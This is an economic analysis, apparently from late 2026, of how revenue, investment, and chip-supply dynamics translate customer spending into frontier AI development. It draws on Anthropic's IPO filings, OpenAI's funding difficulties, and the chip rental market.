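New money may not lead to more research if the company already has plenty. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that Anthropic earned more than $1 billion of interest in six months on its reserves of roughly $130 billion. Among non-bank companies, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had larger reserves at the end of June, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*. Forrester thought after the May funding round that Anthropic had "more money than it can spend", according to its *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise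 AI*.

That was an exaggeration, because Anthropic's compute commitments far exceed its reserves. In its amended filing, the company reported $146.6 billion in cash and other liquid assets. The November proceeds bring that to about $264 billion, before fees and any spending since. That would cover the $69.8 billion in commitments due within a year, even if Anthropic lost all its customers. But its commitments total $895.4 billion, and nearly half of that is due by the end of 2030. After using all its reserves, Anthropic would still need about $180 billion to meet the commitments due by then, plus money for salaries and other expenses.

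An extra $1 billion of investment probably wouldn't have changed Anthropic's research much in late 2026. Extra investment would matter more in 2029 if sales had disappointed, although by then the company would find it harder to raise money.

### When weak sales cut off funding

OpenAI's recent troubles are the best argument that revenue strongly affects investment. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company told investors its annualised revenue would be $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier. OpenAI was trying to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By early December it had cut the target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and was struggling to raise even that.

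The valuation target fell by 11% and the amount of funding by a third. In Dickens's model, the two would have fallen by the same percentage. When investors lose confidence, some ask for a lower price and others don't invest at all, so a company's funding can fall by a much larger percentage than its valuation.

OpenAI's operating loss was about $13.5 billion in its latest reported quarter. At that rate, $10 billion equals about ten weeks of losses, and OpenAI can't make up the difference from savings as easily as Anthropic could. An extra dollar of revenue may well do more to sustain research at OpenAI than at Anthropic, even if it comes from the same sort of subscription.

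The cut had other causes besides the revised revenue figure. Investors complained about how fast OpenAI was spending and how little they could see of its accounts, and technology shares had fallen generally. OpenAI says its annualised revenue grew 70% in the third quarter, but some investors evidently wanted proof that growth would turn into profit. A subscriber who costs more to serve than they pay doesn't provide that proof, and could even put off investors who look closely at costs.

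Weak sales at one company can also worry investors in others. Semiconductor shares fell on confusion over OpenAI's revenue, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, because chip makers depend on AI companies' ability to pay. Damodaran warns that if Anthropic misses its revenue target, its unused compute commitments would raise its risk of default and threaten the suppliers that rely on its payments. In that case, losing customers would do far more damage than the average of $1.45 per dollar suggests, but only if the loss was large and investors expected more to follow.

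Investment can also move from one AI company to another. Landymore reports that an investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI told the Financial Times that "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI". If a customer's payment helps Anthropic raise $1 and OpenAI raises 60 cents less as a result, the industry gains only 40 cents. Dickens's model counts everything one company raises as an addition to the industry's spending, so it would overstate the effect when the companies compete for the same investors.

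### Companies with other sources of money

Google and Meta also develop frontier models, but they earn most of their money from advertising. Google could pay for a great deal of AI research even if it had no AI subscribers, and it doesn't have to persuade outside investors to fund each new model. A $20 Gemini subscription therefore does much less to fund research by raising the company's valuation than a subscription to Anthropic or OpenAI does.

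When a parent company funds AI from its advertising profit, paying customers are still a reason to spend more. Shareholders can also affect that spending. Asianet Newsable reports that one reason institutional investors gave for wanting a lower price for Anthropic was uncertainty about how soon companies such as Amazon and Meta would show profits from AI. A fall in Meta's share price doesn't reduce its advertising income, but it does reduce what the company could raise by selling new shares. Cloud companies and chip makers can't ignore investors either, because they have raised hundreds of billions of dollars for their recent spending, according to Khaleej Times.

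Someone who switches from Claude to Gemini to avoid funding AI development still pays a frontier developer, but probably one whose research depends less on the money.

Cloud companies are also among Anthropic's biggest investors, and much of what they invest comes back to them in arrangements that commentators call circular. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, while Google has committed up to $40 billion, according to Daily Sabah. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and about $114.5 billion with Google.

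In a circular deal, an AI company in effect pays for computing power with shares. Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of shares in an AI company, which spends the money on renting the cloud company's chips. If supplying the chips costs the cloud company $6 billion, it has spent $6 billion to get $10 billion of shares. The AI company has the computing power but no extra cash.

The deal can still speed up frontier development, because the AI company gets to use the chips. But the accounts make the deal look bigger than it is, because the same $10 billion appears both as investment in the AI company and as sales at the cloud company. Investors may then read the sales as evidence of demand for AI, although no customer outside the two companies has paid anything.

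The buyers in November's $26.0 billion private sale were Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC, which all either rent out computing power or make chips and parts for it. They received non-voting shares, which Anthropic issues mainly to "strategic business partners", according to the prospectus. A supplier has an extra reason to invest, because the money helps a large customer keep buying. Its decision may therefore depend less on this quarter's revenue than a pension fund's would. Without the private sale, the average for November falls from $1.45 to $1.13 per dollar of revenue.

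Circular investment can't replace customers altogether. If Amazon and Google invested the full amounts above and Anthropic sent every dollar back, Anthropic would still owe Amazon $77 billion and Google $74.5 billion, about two-thirds of what it has promised them. That money has to come from customers or from investors who expect customers to pay.

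## How computing capacity responds to demand

Money speeds up AI research only if it buys something researchers can use, and they mostly need computing power. When chips are scarce, a buyer may get chips that someone else would have used. How much capacity a purchase adds depends on how easily producers can make more.

### How much of an extra order becomes extra output

If buyers want slightly more chips than before at the current price, the price rises. Producers then make more chips, and some buyers settle for fewer. The price stops rising once producers are making as many chips as buyers still want.

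The *price elasticity of supply*, e_s, is the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by 1%. The *price elasticity of demand*, e_d, is the percentage change in how much buyers want after the same price rise. It is negative because buyers want less at a higher price, so the formulas use its absolute value, |e_d|.

Call the original quantity Q, the extra quantity wanted at the old price D, and the proportional rise in price p. Producers then make e_s × Q × p more chips, and buyers give up |e_d| × Q × p. Every extra chip comes either from a factory or from another buyer, so

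D = (e_s × Q × p) + (|e_d| × Q × p).

Solving for the price rise gives p = (D ÷ Q) ÷ (e_s + |e_d|). Putting that back into the expression for extra output gives

extra output ÷ extra demand = e_s ÷ (e_s + |e_d|).

Suppose a market sells 1 million chips a month, a new buyer wants 10,000 more, and the elasticity of demand, |e_d|, is 1. The elasticities in this example are illustrative, not measurements of the chip market.

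| Elasticity of supply | Price rise | Extra chips made | Chips other buyers give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91% | 909 | 9,091 |
| 2 | 0.33% | 6,667 | 3,333 |
| Very large | Almost none | Almost 10,000 | Almost none |

The result also depends on how readily other buyers give up chips when the price rises. If the elasticity of demand, |e_d|, is 0.2 instead of 1 and the elasticity of supply is 0.1, a third of the extra demand turns into extra output, up from 9%. Because other buyers are less willing to give up their chips, the price rises by 3.3%, and producers increase output more in response. AI companies racing each other may well be this reluctant to give up chips.

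The formula assumes that many producers compete and that the price moves freely, which doesn't describe AI hardware well. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes most of the hardware industry as a set of oligopolies, in which a few firms earn high profits and newcomers struggle to get in. Such a firm might respond to extra demand mostly by raising its price, or it might keep its price and make customers wait. The exact fractions therefore aren't reliable, but it's still true that the harder it is to expand output, the more a purchase takes from other buyers.

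Expanding output gets easier with time. An elasticity of 0.1 might suit the next few months, and 2 might suit the next several years.

### Within months

Anthropic says in its prospectus that its compute "did not fluctuate with in-period demand", according to Tom's Hardware. The company had bought most of its capacity 12 to 18 months earlier, so when demand surged, it earned more revenue from roughly the same machines. Revenue per dollar of compute rose from 40 cents in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

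More efficient software can let the same number of chips do more work. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its new model Opus 5.5 cost customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5, partly because it was more efficient, and that it had kept its margins. If the computing needed per task also fell by 40%, the same chips could complete about two-thirds more tasks.

The effect of an extra request depends on whether the chips are busy. In the middle of the night, some chips may be idle, so the request doesn't take capacity from anyone else. At a busy hour, another customer may have to wait or go elsewhere, the requester may reach a usage limit, or researchers may lose time on the chips.

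Anthropic mostly seems to have made customers go without. In late 2025 its coding tool, Claude Code, became so popular that the company couldn't meet demand. It limited free use of its products and raised some prices, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*. The higher prices work as the formula predicts, since customers who care least about the product drop out. Usage limits don't sort people this way, so someone with an urgent job may hit a limit while someone else is using the product for something trivial.

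Anthropic can also rent more chips at short notice, though at a higher price. These rentals made up about half of its compute spending in the third quarter of 2026, and its revenue per dollar spent on compute fell to about $1.70.

These rentals show that the elasticity of supply can be high for a single company even when it is close to zero for the industry. Anthropic expanded quickly without adding to the world's capacity, because the chips were already in data centres. It got them by outbidding other customers or by persuading the owners to rent them out. "Anthropic is gobbling up a lot of the capacity," Erik Bernhardsson, who runs the computing company Modal, told The Indian Express.

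The effect of buying computing power on frontier AI development depends as much on who loses the chips as on how many new ones manufacturers make. If Anthropic outbids another frontier developer, research moves from that company to Anthropic. If it outbids a company outside frontier AI, frontier developers have more computing power even without any new chips.

### When customers take chips from researchers

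*Crowding out* happens inside an AI company when serving customers uses chips that researchers would otherwise have had. It can slow research if the chips are all busy, the company puts paying customers first, and it can't rent more at a price it is willing to pay. According to Financial Express, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may fail to train competitive models or serve customers adequately if it allocates compute badly across its workloads.

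Losing chips doesn't always delay research. A team that is waiting for a security review or still working out what to try next can lend its machines for a week without losing much progress. A company would also probably take chips from smaller experiments rather than from a large training run, which needs thousands of them connected together.

Suppose a company uses 40,000 chips to serve customers and 60,000 for research. Demand unexpectedly rises by 10%, so the company moves 4,000 chips from research to serving. If chips it had already ordered arrive three months later and fill the gap, researchers will have lost the equivalent of six days of work on all 60,000 chips.

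The delay is longer if the company has no chips already on order. Suppose it responds to the new demand by ordering 10,000 chips, which take 15 months to arrive. By then, researchers have lost the equivalent of a month's work. Of the new chips, 4,000 take over the extra serving, so researchers get their borrowed chips back, and the other 6,000 go to research. Those 6,000 take ten months to make up the lost work. Until month 25, research is therefore behind where it would have been without the new demand, and after that it is ahead.

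In general,

time to catch up = lead time × (1 + chips borrowed ÷ extra research chips).

With these numbers, that is 15 × (1 + 4,000 ÷ 6,000) = 25 months.

This example depends on the company ordering more chips than its new customers need. If it orders only 4,000, researchers get back the chips they lent but never make up the lost month. A larger order is more likely when customers are cheap to serve, because their payments leave money for research chips. In this example, customers who barely cover the cost of serving them could slow research even though the company's total capacity grows.

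There's little sign that customers crowded out research at Anthropic over the past year. The estimated share of its compute going to training, research and internal use rose between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, even though customers wanted more than the company could supply. But half-yearly totals could easily obscure a few weeks when customers took compute from research, and researchers might have had even more chips if fewer people had been using Claude.

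### Over years

In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to buy access to as many as one million TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said that the deal would help it meet "exponentially growing demand", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic announces massive AI chip deal with Google*. The company expected to have more than a gigawatt of new capacity running by the end of 2026, about 14 months later. (The industry measures data centres by the electricity they can draw. One gigawatt is a billion watts.)

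An AI company's current sales affect its later computing capacity through forecasts. The company uses its growth to forecast how much computing its customers and researchers will want, then signs contracts based on that forecast. Suppliers use those contracts to justify buying chips and building data centres. The customers whose purchases influenced the forecast may have left by the time the machines are running.

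The forecast can easily be wrong. In December 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the amount of computing the company would need as a "cone of uncertainty". If it ordered too little, it would have to turn customers away, and if it ordered too much, it might not be able to pay.

Anthropic's shortage of computing power led it to order much more. Its minimum purchase commitments, excluding leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later. The most it might pay SpaceX for computing rose from $84.5 billion in a September draft of the prospectus to $120.5 billion in the version published in October. Reuters described the draft in *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, published by CNA.

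Computing capacity comes online more slowly than companies sign contracts for it. People familiar with Anthropic's plans told The Indian Express that the company expected more than 3.5 gigawatts in 2026 and aimed to double that in 2027. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, added up the announced deals and estimated that Anthropic's capacity would grow from 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to more than 30 by the end of the decade, though it warns that its timing could be imprecise.

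Customer demand is only part of the reason for this. Anthropic also wants chips for research, and would want them even if its sales stopped growing. It says that staying at the frontier depends on having enough compute for "all our workloads". Competitors' orders also give it a reason to buy early, before they take the available capacity. Growing sales may increase Anthropic's ability to pay for more chips more than its desire for them.

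Computing capacity that a company builds for customers spends much of its time serving them, and research benefits from the part they don't use. For example, a company might install 1,000 chips for the busiest hours of the day, while its customers need only 600 on average. Researchers could use the spare capacity for experiments that are easy to stop and restart, which would be equivalent to having up to 400 chips running around the clock. They would get less if the company also had customers willing to wait until night for a discount.

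### Paying for chips whether or not anyone uses them

By November 2026 Anthropic had about $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, almost all for compute and infrastructure, according to Asianet Newsable. The total was slightly higher than in its previous filing. The company also had agreements without a fixed price that could cost another $150 billion to $175 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

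Cloud companies often require large customers to promise to spend a minimum amount. If Anthropic spends less with Google or Amazon than it promised, it has to pay the difference. According to CNA, about 80% of the $518 billion in the September draft was either impossible to cancel or payable regardless of use.

The table shows some of the largest contracts as they stood in the October filing, based on Tom's Hardware's summary.

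| Supplier | Amount | What happens if Anthropic needs less |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2bn in rent | It keeps paying, since only a default ends the leases |
| Google | At least $114.5bn until July 2033 | It pays the shortfall |
| Amazon | At least $110bn until April 2036 | It pays the shortfall |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5bn into 2029 | It can cancel with 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027 |
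| Nscale, a data-centre company | Up to $44.6bn into 2033 | It pays only for capacity that Nscale delivers, but can rarely cancel |

Suppose a company has committed to spending $10 billion on computing next year, but then loses enough customers that it needs only $9 billion worth. It still has to pay the full $10 billion. Rather than leave the spare chips idle, it would probably relax its usage limits, cut prices to attract other customers, or give the chips to its researchers. In the last case, losing customers gives researchers more computing power for a while, although the company has less money for everything else.

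This doesn't mean that leaving has no effect until the contracts expire. A growing company doesn't have to cancel anything when it loses customers, because it can order less next time. Anthropic was still signing new contracts in October 2026, so a customer who left then could have affected its next orders. With a lead time of 12 to 18 months, the difference would mostly show up in how many chips it had in late 2027 or 2028. (One subscriber is tiny compared with a contract, which raises a separate question about thresholds.)

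Existing contracts matter more if demand stops growing. Anthropic would then have no new orders to cut, and its quickest way to save money would be to cancel its contract with SpaceX, which costs about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is delivered. But SpaceX would still have the chips, and it develops its own AI models, so frontier developers as a whole might have just as much computing power even though Anthropic would have less.

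Weak sales could also make the chips more expensive for Anthropic. It can cover some of its lease payments by issuing up to $42 billion of convertible notes to Broadcom. The interest rate is normally 9%, but it rises to 13% if Anthropic fails to meet certain revenue conditions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*.

Even if Anthropic couldn't pay at all, the chips would probably go to someone else. In October 2026 a group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to provide $63 billion for a new company that will buy Broadcom chips and equipment and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom promised to cover part of the loss if Anthropic defaults. For example, if Anthropic still owed $50 billion and the equipment sold for $30 billion, Broadcom would pay $6.25 billion to bring the total recovered to 72.5% of the debt, leaving a loss of $13.75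 billion.

The new owner might get less use from the chips. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that Google's TPUs, which Broadcom makes, are harder to lease again than Nvidia's chips because fewer customers can use them.

### Memory, packaging and power

An AI chip needs several parts from different suppliers, and a shortage of any one can hold up the rest. The processor does the calculations. Stacks of fast memory next to it hold the numbers that make up the model and pass them to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy. *Advanced packaging* joins the processor and memory with very fine connections. The finished chips need a building with cooling, network equipment and enough electricity.

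The number of chips a company can run is therefore the smallest of

(processors, memory, packaging, powered space),

with each measured by how many chips it is enough for. Suppose suppliers can make 1.2 million processors, memory for 1 million chips and packaging for 1.1 million, and data centres have power for 1.3 million. Only 1 million chips will run. Another packaging plant would change nothing, and extra demand for AI would mostly raise the price of memory. If memory makers expanded by 20%, packaging would become the limit, and the total would rise by only 10%.

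The supply of both memory and processors is hard to expand quickly. Carpinelli and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that memory is an expensive part of AI chips and is supplied by Micron in the United States and several Asian companies. A factory for the most advanced processors costs tens of billions of dollars, and few people have the expertise to make one produce enough working chips to justify that cost. Anthropic warned in its November 2026 prospectus that most of the world's advanced chip-making capacity is in Taiwan, mainly at TSMC. New plants elsewhere are at an early stage and may not reduce dependence on Taiwan much in the foreseeable future, according to Financial Express.

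Packaging has to expand along with processors and memory. 22V Research reported in September 2026 that Anthropic wanted 5 gigawatts of capacity from Broadcom in 2027 and 10 gigawatts in 2028. Doubling the number of processors wouldn't fill the larger order unless memory and packaging also grew. Outsiders can't easily tell which part is scarcest at any moment, because suppliers and large customers negotiate much of the quantity and price in private.

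In September 2026 Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, said that electricity and workers were both in very short supply. The company originally wanted larger sites, but The Indian Express reports that it began considering 200-megawatt sites and later 50-megawatt ones. Anthropic would need 70 of the 50-megawatt sites to add 3.5 gigawatts, roughly what it hoped to gain in 2027.

Connecting a large data centre to the electricity grid may require new lines, other upgrades and more power stations. On 18 June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates electricity transmission between US states, ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Better rules could speed up connections but wouldn't by themselves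 increase the supply of electricity.

Companies can get around some of these limits and add some capacity by paying more, though each workaround usually costs more than the last. Anthropic has worked with former cryptocurrency miners, which already have land and power, and considered converting old coal plants. It is open to supplementing small sites with batteries and natural gas. One of its partners, TeraWulf, was competing for electricians with the owners of the Buffalo Bills' stadium, so the two companies asked the local union for electricians who would travel from elsewhere. TeraWulf's chief executive said this would make the project more expensive.

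### How higher prices pay for later expansion

When producers can't make much more, extra demand mostly raises the price of what they already make. Suppose buyers spend $100 billion a year on chips, and demand at the old price rises by 1%. If the price elasticity of demand, |e_d|, is 1, they spend about $1 billion more however easily producers can expand, but the elasticity of supply determines how much of that money buys additional chips. If it is 0.1, about $0.91 billion goes to higher prices for chips that producers would have made anyway. If it is 2, only about $0.33 billion does, and the rest pays for more chips.

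The same thing can happen with cloud computing. Amazon, Google and Microsoft haven't been willing to supply all the capacity Anthropic wants, which pushes up its costs, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*. They also need chips for their own AI products. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that they could put those needs first. Paying them more might persuade them to give up some chips, but that only moves existing capacity around.

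Higher prices can still lead to more capacity later. They give suppliers money to build with and make new factories and data centres look more profitable to lenders and investors. The second effect is probably more important, because a supplier with little cash can borrow to build a factory if lenders expect high prices to last. Even a rich supplier has no reason to build one if it expects prices to collapse before the factory opens.

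Long contracts matter because a few months of high prices won't justify a factory that takes years to build and years more to pay for itself. A customer that promises to pay until 2033 takes on some of the risk that demand will disappear, and the supplier can show the contract to its lenders. Anthropic's obligation to pay regardless of use is a burden to it, but makes it safer for other companies to expand.

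Suppliers may still choose to expand less than buyers would like. In an industry with only a few firms, each knows that extra output could lower the price of everything it sells. A firm that expects newcomers to struggle may be content to keep prices high. The long-run elasticity of supply could then be well below what one would expect from the cost of building factories alone, and more of each extra dollar buyers spend would become profit.

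The industry may also build too much capacity. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost about $103 billion a year on average once suppliers deliver the capacity. That is more than Anthropic's run-rate revenue of $81 billion at the end of October 2026. Understanding AI argues that the company could struggle to pay if growth slows much further.

If that happened, chips that companies had ordered for customers would become available for other work, and the price of renting them would fall. A developer that still had money could then train a new model more cheaply. The low prices wouldn't last, because AI chips need replacing after a few years and suppliers would have little reason to build more at those prices. Until then, purchases that customers made during the boom could help a company they had never paid develop frontier models.

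## Buying or renting chips instead of model access

Universities, start-ups, AI safety groups and governments that want to study AI can pay Anthropic or OpenAI for access to a model, or they can rent chips and run their own experiments. If they rent chips, the money goes to a cloud provider, and some of it reaches chip designers and manufacturers. This spending can still affect frontier development, because frontier companies get their chips from many of the same suppliers.

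As with other chip purchases, frontier companies may at first get fewer chips and pay more for them, but later benefit from the factories and better chips that the money helps fund.

### Who receives the rent

A company that rents out chips may also develop frontier models. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A university that rents from Google pays the company that trains Gemini, and Amazon and Microsoft own shares in Anthropic. Smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave don't train frontier models, but CoreWeave rents chips to Anthropic.

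Only part of the rent pays for chips. For frontier models trained up to 2023, Cottier and colleagues estimate that AI chips made up 44% of the cost of hardware and energy. Other server parts made up 29%, and the network connecting the servers 17%. Rent also covers the building and the cloud company's profit, so probably less than 44 cents of each dollar of rent goes towards chips.

Very little of that becomes chip research. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion and kept 67 cents of each dollar as operating profit. Making and supplying the products took 25 cents. The remaining 8 cents covered all operating expenses, including research, sales and administration. A dollar of rent therefore pays for at most 3 or 4 cents of research at Nvidia, compared with the roughly 60 cents of each dollar of revenue that Anthropic spent on research and development. (Nvidia's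 suppliers do some research of their own, which these figures leave out.)

An extra dollar of revenue may add even less to Nvidia's research than the average dollar does. Nvidia's quarterly revenue grew by $58.8 billion in a year, while its quarterly operating expenses grew by $3.4 billion, or about 6 cents per additional dollar of revenue. It also gave shareholders $28.1 billion in the quarter, three times its operating expenses, so a lack of money probably isn't limiting its research.

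### One thousand chips for a year

Suppose a safety group rents 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, the most widely used AI chips of 2023 and 2024. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two prices for mid-October: $2.74 an hour in actual transactions and $3.53 in advertisements. At the lower price, the year costs

1,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $2.74 ≈ $24 million.

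Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures other chips in *H100-equivalents*, based on how many simple calculations each can do per second. One Google TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3 H100s. The measure is rough because real performance can differ from the specifications.

| | H100-equivalents | 1,000 H100s as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold worldwide in 2025 | 13.3 million | 0.0075% |
| Chips running worldwide, end of 2025 | 16 million | 0.006% |
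| Five leading frontier developers, end of 2025 | 6.1 million | 0.016% |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 0.057% |

The developers' fleet sizes are Epoch AI's middle estimates, and OpenAI's could plausibly be anywhere from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents. The first row is calculated from two figures in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026): the world had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the total had tripled during the year. The shares would be smaller today because the industry has kept growing.

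The safety group's 1,000 chips equal about 40 minutes of production at 2025's average rate, or about half an hour at the faster fourth-quarter rate. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's shipments that quarter at 2.96 million H100-equivalents, or 65.5% of the total, which implies about 4.5 million from all the companies included.

If OpenAI would otherwise have used all 1,000 chips, it loses as much computing over the year as its whole fleet does in five hours. But most of the chips would probably have gone to someone else. The five frontier developers used about 38% of running chips, and they are probably less willing than other customers to give up chips when prices rise.

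For illustration, suppose frontier developers account for 40% of demand, with an elasticity of 0.25, and everyone else has an elasticity of 1.5. The overall elasticity of demand is then 1, and the supply-and-demand formula used earlier for new chips gives these results:

| | Supply elasticity 0.1 | Supply elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra chips made | 91 | 667 |
| Chips frontier developers give up | 91 | 33 |
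| Chips other buyers give up | 818 | 300 |

Losing 91 chips for a year sets the five developers back by about eight minutes of their combined work. If they gave up chips as readily as everyone else, they would lose 364 chips, or about half an hour of work. A method that the safety group discovers and publishes could easily speed up or slow down frontier development by more than that.

The first column is more realistic for a one-year rental. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, renting less than $30 million of chips involves almost no delay, while new data centres and chip factories take years. But the research firm SemiAnalysis found in early 2026 that every type of Nvidia chip was sold out for immediate rental, as Longport reports.

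The rental also makes computing slightly more expensive for OpenAI. If the supply elasticity is 0.1, the rental raises rents by about 0.006%. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, so it would pay up to $900,000 more, or much less if most of its contracts had fixed prices.

### More factories and cheaper chips

Nvidia has to order parts well before it sells the finished chips. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, and the latest increase was mostly for memory. This is a large supply response, though it will take several years for all the new memory to arrive.

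Outside buyers probably contributed to it. Nvidia sold $47.5 billion of data-centre products in the quarter to customers other than the largest cloud companies, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Those customers include smaller cloud companies that rent chips to frontier developers, so outside buyers accounted for only part of that amount.

Losing a group of renters can also reduce capacity. Nvidia has reportedly told cloud companies that at least 51% of their services under new contracts must go to non-Chinese customers. Chinese companies have been the biggest clients of data centres in Southeast Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that some data centres may have to reduce supply if they can't find other customers.

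A larger market can make each chip cheaper to produce. The average cost is

design cost ÷ number of chips + production cost per chip.

If a chip costs $5 billion to design and each copy costs $5,000 to make, the average cost per chip is $10,000 when 1 million are made and $6,000 when 5 million are made. Factories also tend to produce fewer faulty chips as they gain experience.

Frontier companies benefit only if the seller passes the savings on. Nvidia's sales doubled in the year to the latest quarter, while its *gross margin*, the share of revenue left after the cost of making and supplying its products, rose from 73.4% to 74.8%. At the latest margin, its prices were about four times that cost.

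Customers still got more for their money because the chips improved. Epoch AI says AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, which more than doubles their cost-effectiveness in three years. Some of this improvement would have happened in a smaller market, but nobody knows how much.

A small drop in the price of computing would be enough to offset the higher rents. Suppose a market that is 1% larger eventually makes computing 0.3% cheaper. If the safety group's rental, equal to 0.0075% of a year's production, led to a matching order for new chips, it would make computing about 0.002% cheaper. A company that spends $16 billion a year on computing would then save $360,000 a year, and after three years the savings would exceed the $900,000 it paid in higher rents. But the 0.3% is a guess. With a smaller figure, the savings might never exceed the higher rents,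 so it is uncertain whether the rental would help or hurt the company in the long run.

### What games players paid for

For years, gamers bought chips that later turned out to be good for AI. Graphics processors draw games by doing the same simple arithmetic for huge numbers of pixels in parallel, and neural networks also need huge amounts of simple arithmetic that can be done in parallel. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that let programmers use its graphics processors for other calculations. In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto used two gaming cards to train AlexNet, which recognised images far better than its competitors.

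Few people seem to have seen this coming. For decades the US agency in charge of export controls "barely cared" about graphics processors, according to Oracle's *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (2024). (Oracle rents out chips and was arguing against new export rules.)

Games players therefore helped pay for AI hardware, though few of them had any interest in AI. This shows that a purchase can support a technology the buyer has never heard of, but not how much one graphics card contributed. If 1% fewer people had bought cards in 2005, Nvidia might have released the same chips on the same dates and made slightly less profit. Without any games market, cheap parallel chips might have arrived years later, or someone might have developed them for scientific computing. The story is also famous because the chips turned out to be useful, and buyers of many other products may have paid for technology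 that never found a second use.

Researchers' purchases are better evidence that a few buyers can matter. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads a research group at Nvidia, was among the first to notice researchers buying its graphics processors to train AI models in the early-to-mid 2010s. Fortune (2026) reports that this helped persuade Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, to focus the company on AI. The researchers presumably bought far fewer cards than games players did, but Nvidia learned about a new market from them, whereas it wouldn't learn much from another order of 1,000 AI chips today.

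Gamers and AI companies now compete for some of the same hardware. Nvidia's graphics segment earned $9.8 billion of the company's $115.8 billion in revenue last quarter. Chinese companies bought more than a million gaming and workstation cards in 2026 to make up for a shortage of AI chips, so a gamer who buys a powerful card may be keeping it from an AI company.

### New, used and idle chips

Someone who buys a used chip pays its previous owner, and the manufacturer gets nothing from the sale. But demand for used chips can encourage people to buy new ones. If a cloud company pays $30,000 for a chip and expects to resell it for $10,000, its net cost is $20,000. If the expected resale price rises to $12,000, the net cost falls by 10%, and the company may order more chips.

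Buying used chips doesn't necessarily leave more chips for others either. Chips normally lose value quickly as better ones come out, and Cottier and colleagues assume a loss of about 28% in the first year. But in 2026 demand was so high that older chips became more expensive to rent. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that rents had risen since January by 160% for the H200, released in 2024, and by 35% for the H100. The six-year-old A100 also became more expensive to rent.

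Frontier companies are unlikely to need the oldest chips. Nvidia's V100 is almost ten years old but can still run some medium-sized language models, according to iXBT's *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026). By the end of 2025, most of OpenAI's computing power came from Nvidia's much newer Blackwell chips. Researchers elsewhere often use older hardware. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts 15,327 citations of the A100 in research papers and 902 of Blackwell chips. If a university buys used A100s, most of them would probably otherwise have gone to other universities and smaller companies.

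A university with spare power and space could buy chips that their owner has no way to run, and use them without taking working capacity from anyone. In October 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company might have chips in storage because it had nowhere to plug them in (quoted in Tunguz, *What if we run out of capacity*). But idle chips were rarely available to rent by November 2026, when Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that cloud companies' Nvidia chips were all in use (ITHome, *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*).

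A crash might leave plenty of idle chips. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a policy paper, proposes that the US government turn data centres that lose their customers into a public cloud. This would give public researchers computing power without requiring new factories. However, if investors expected the government to pay a good price for failed data centres, they would have less reason to worry about building too many now, so the plan could increase capacity years before the government bought anything.

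### Running an open-weight model

The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the numbers that make up the model, so anyone with suitable chips can run it. Someone who runs it on rented chips usually pays the developer nothing.

The business in the earlier example spends $10,000 a month on Claude. If it buys directly, Anthropic keeps $8,500 after the extra cost of serving it. The same $10,000 would rent five H100s around the clock at $2.74 an hour each. At most $4,400 of that would go towards chips, and less than $350 of it towards Nvidia's research. If the business wants to avoid funding frontier development, renting chips looks much better, especially from a cloud company that doesn't train frontier models.

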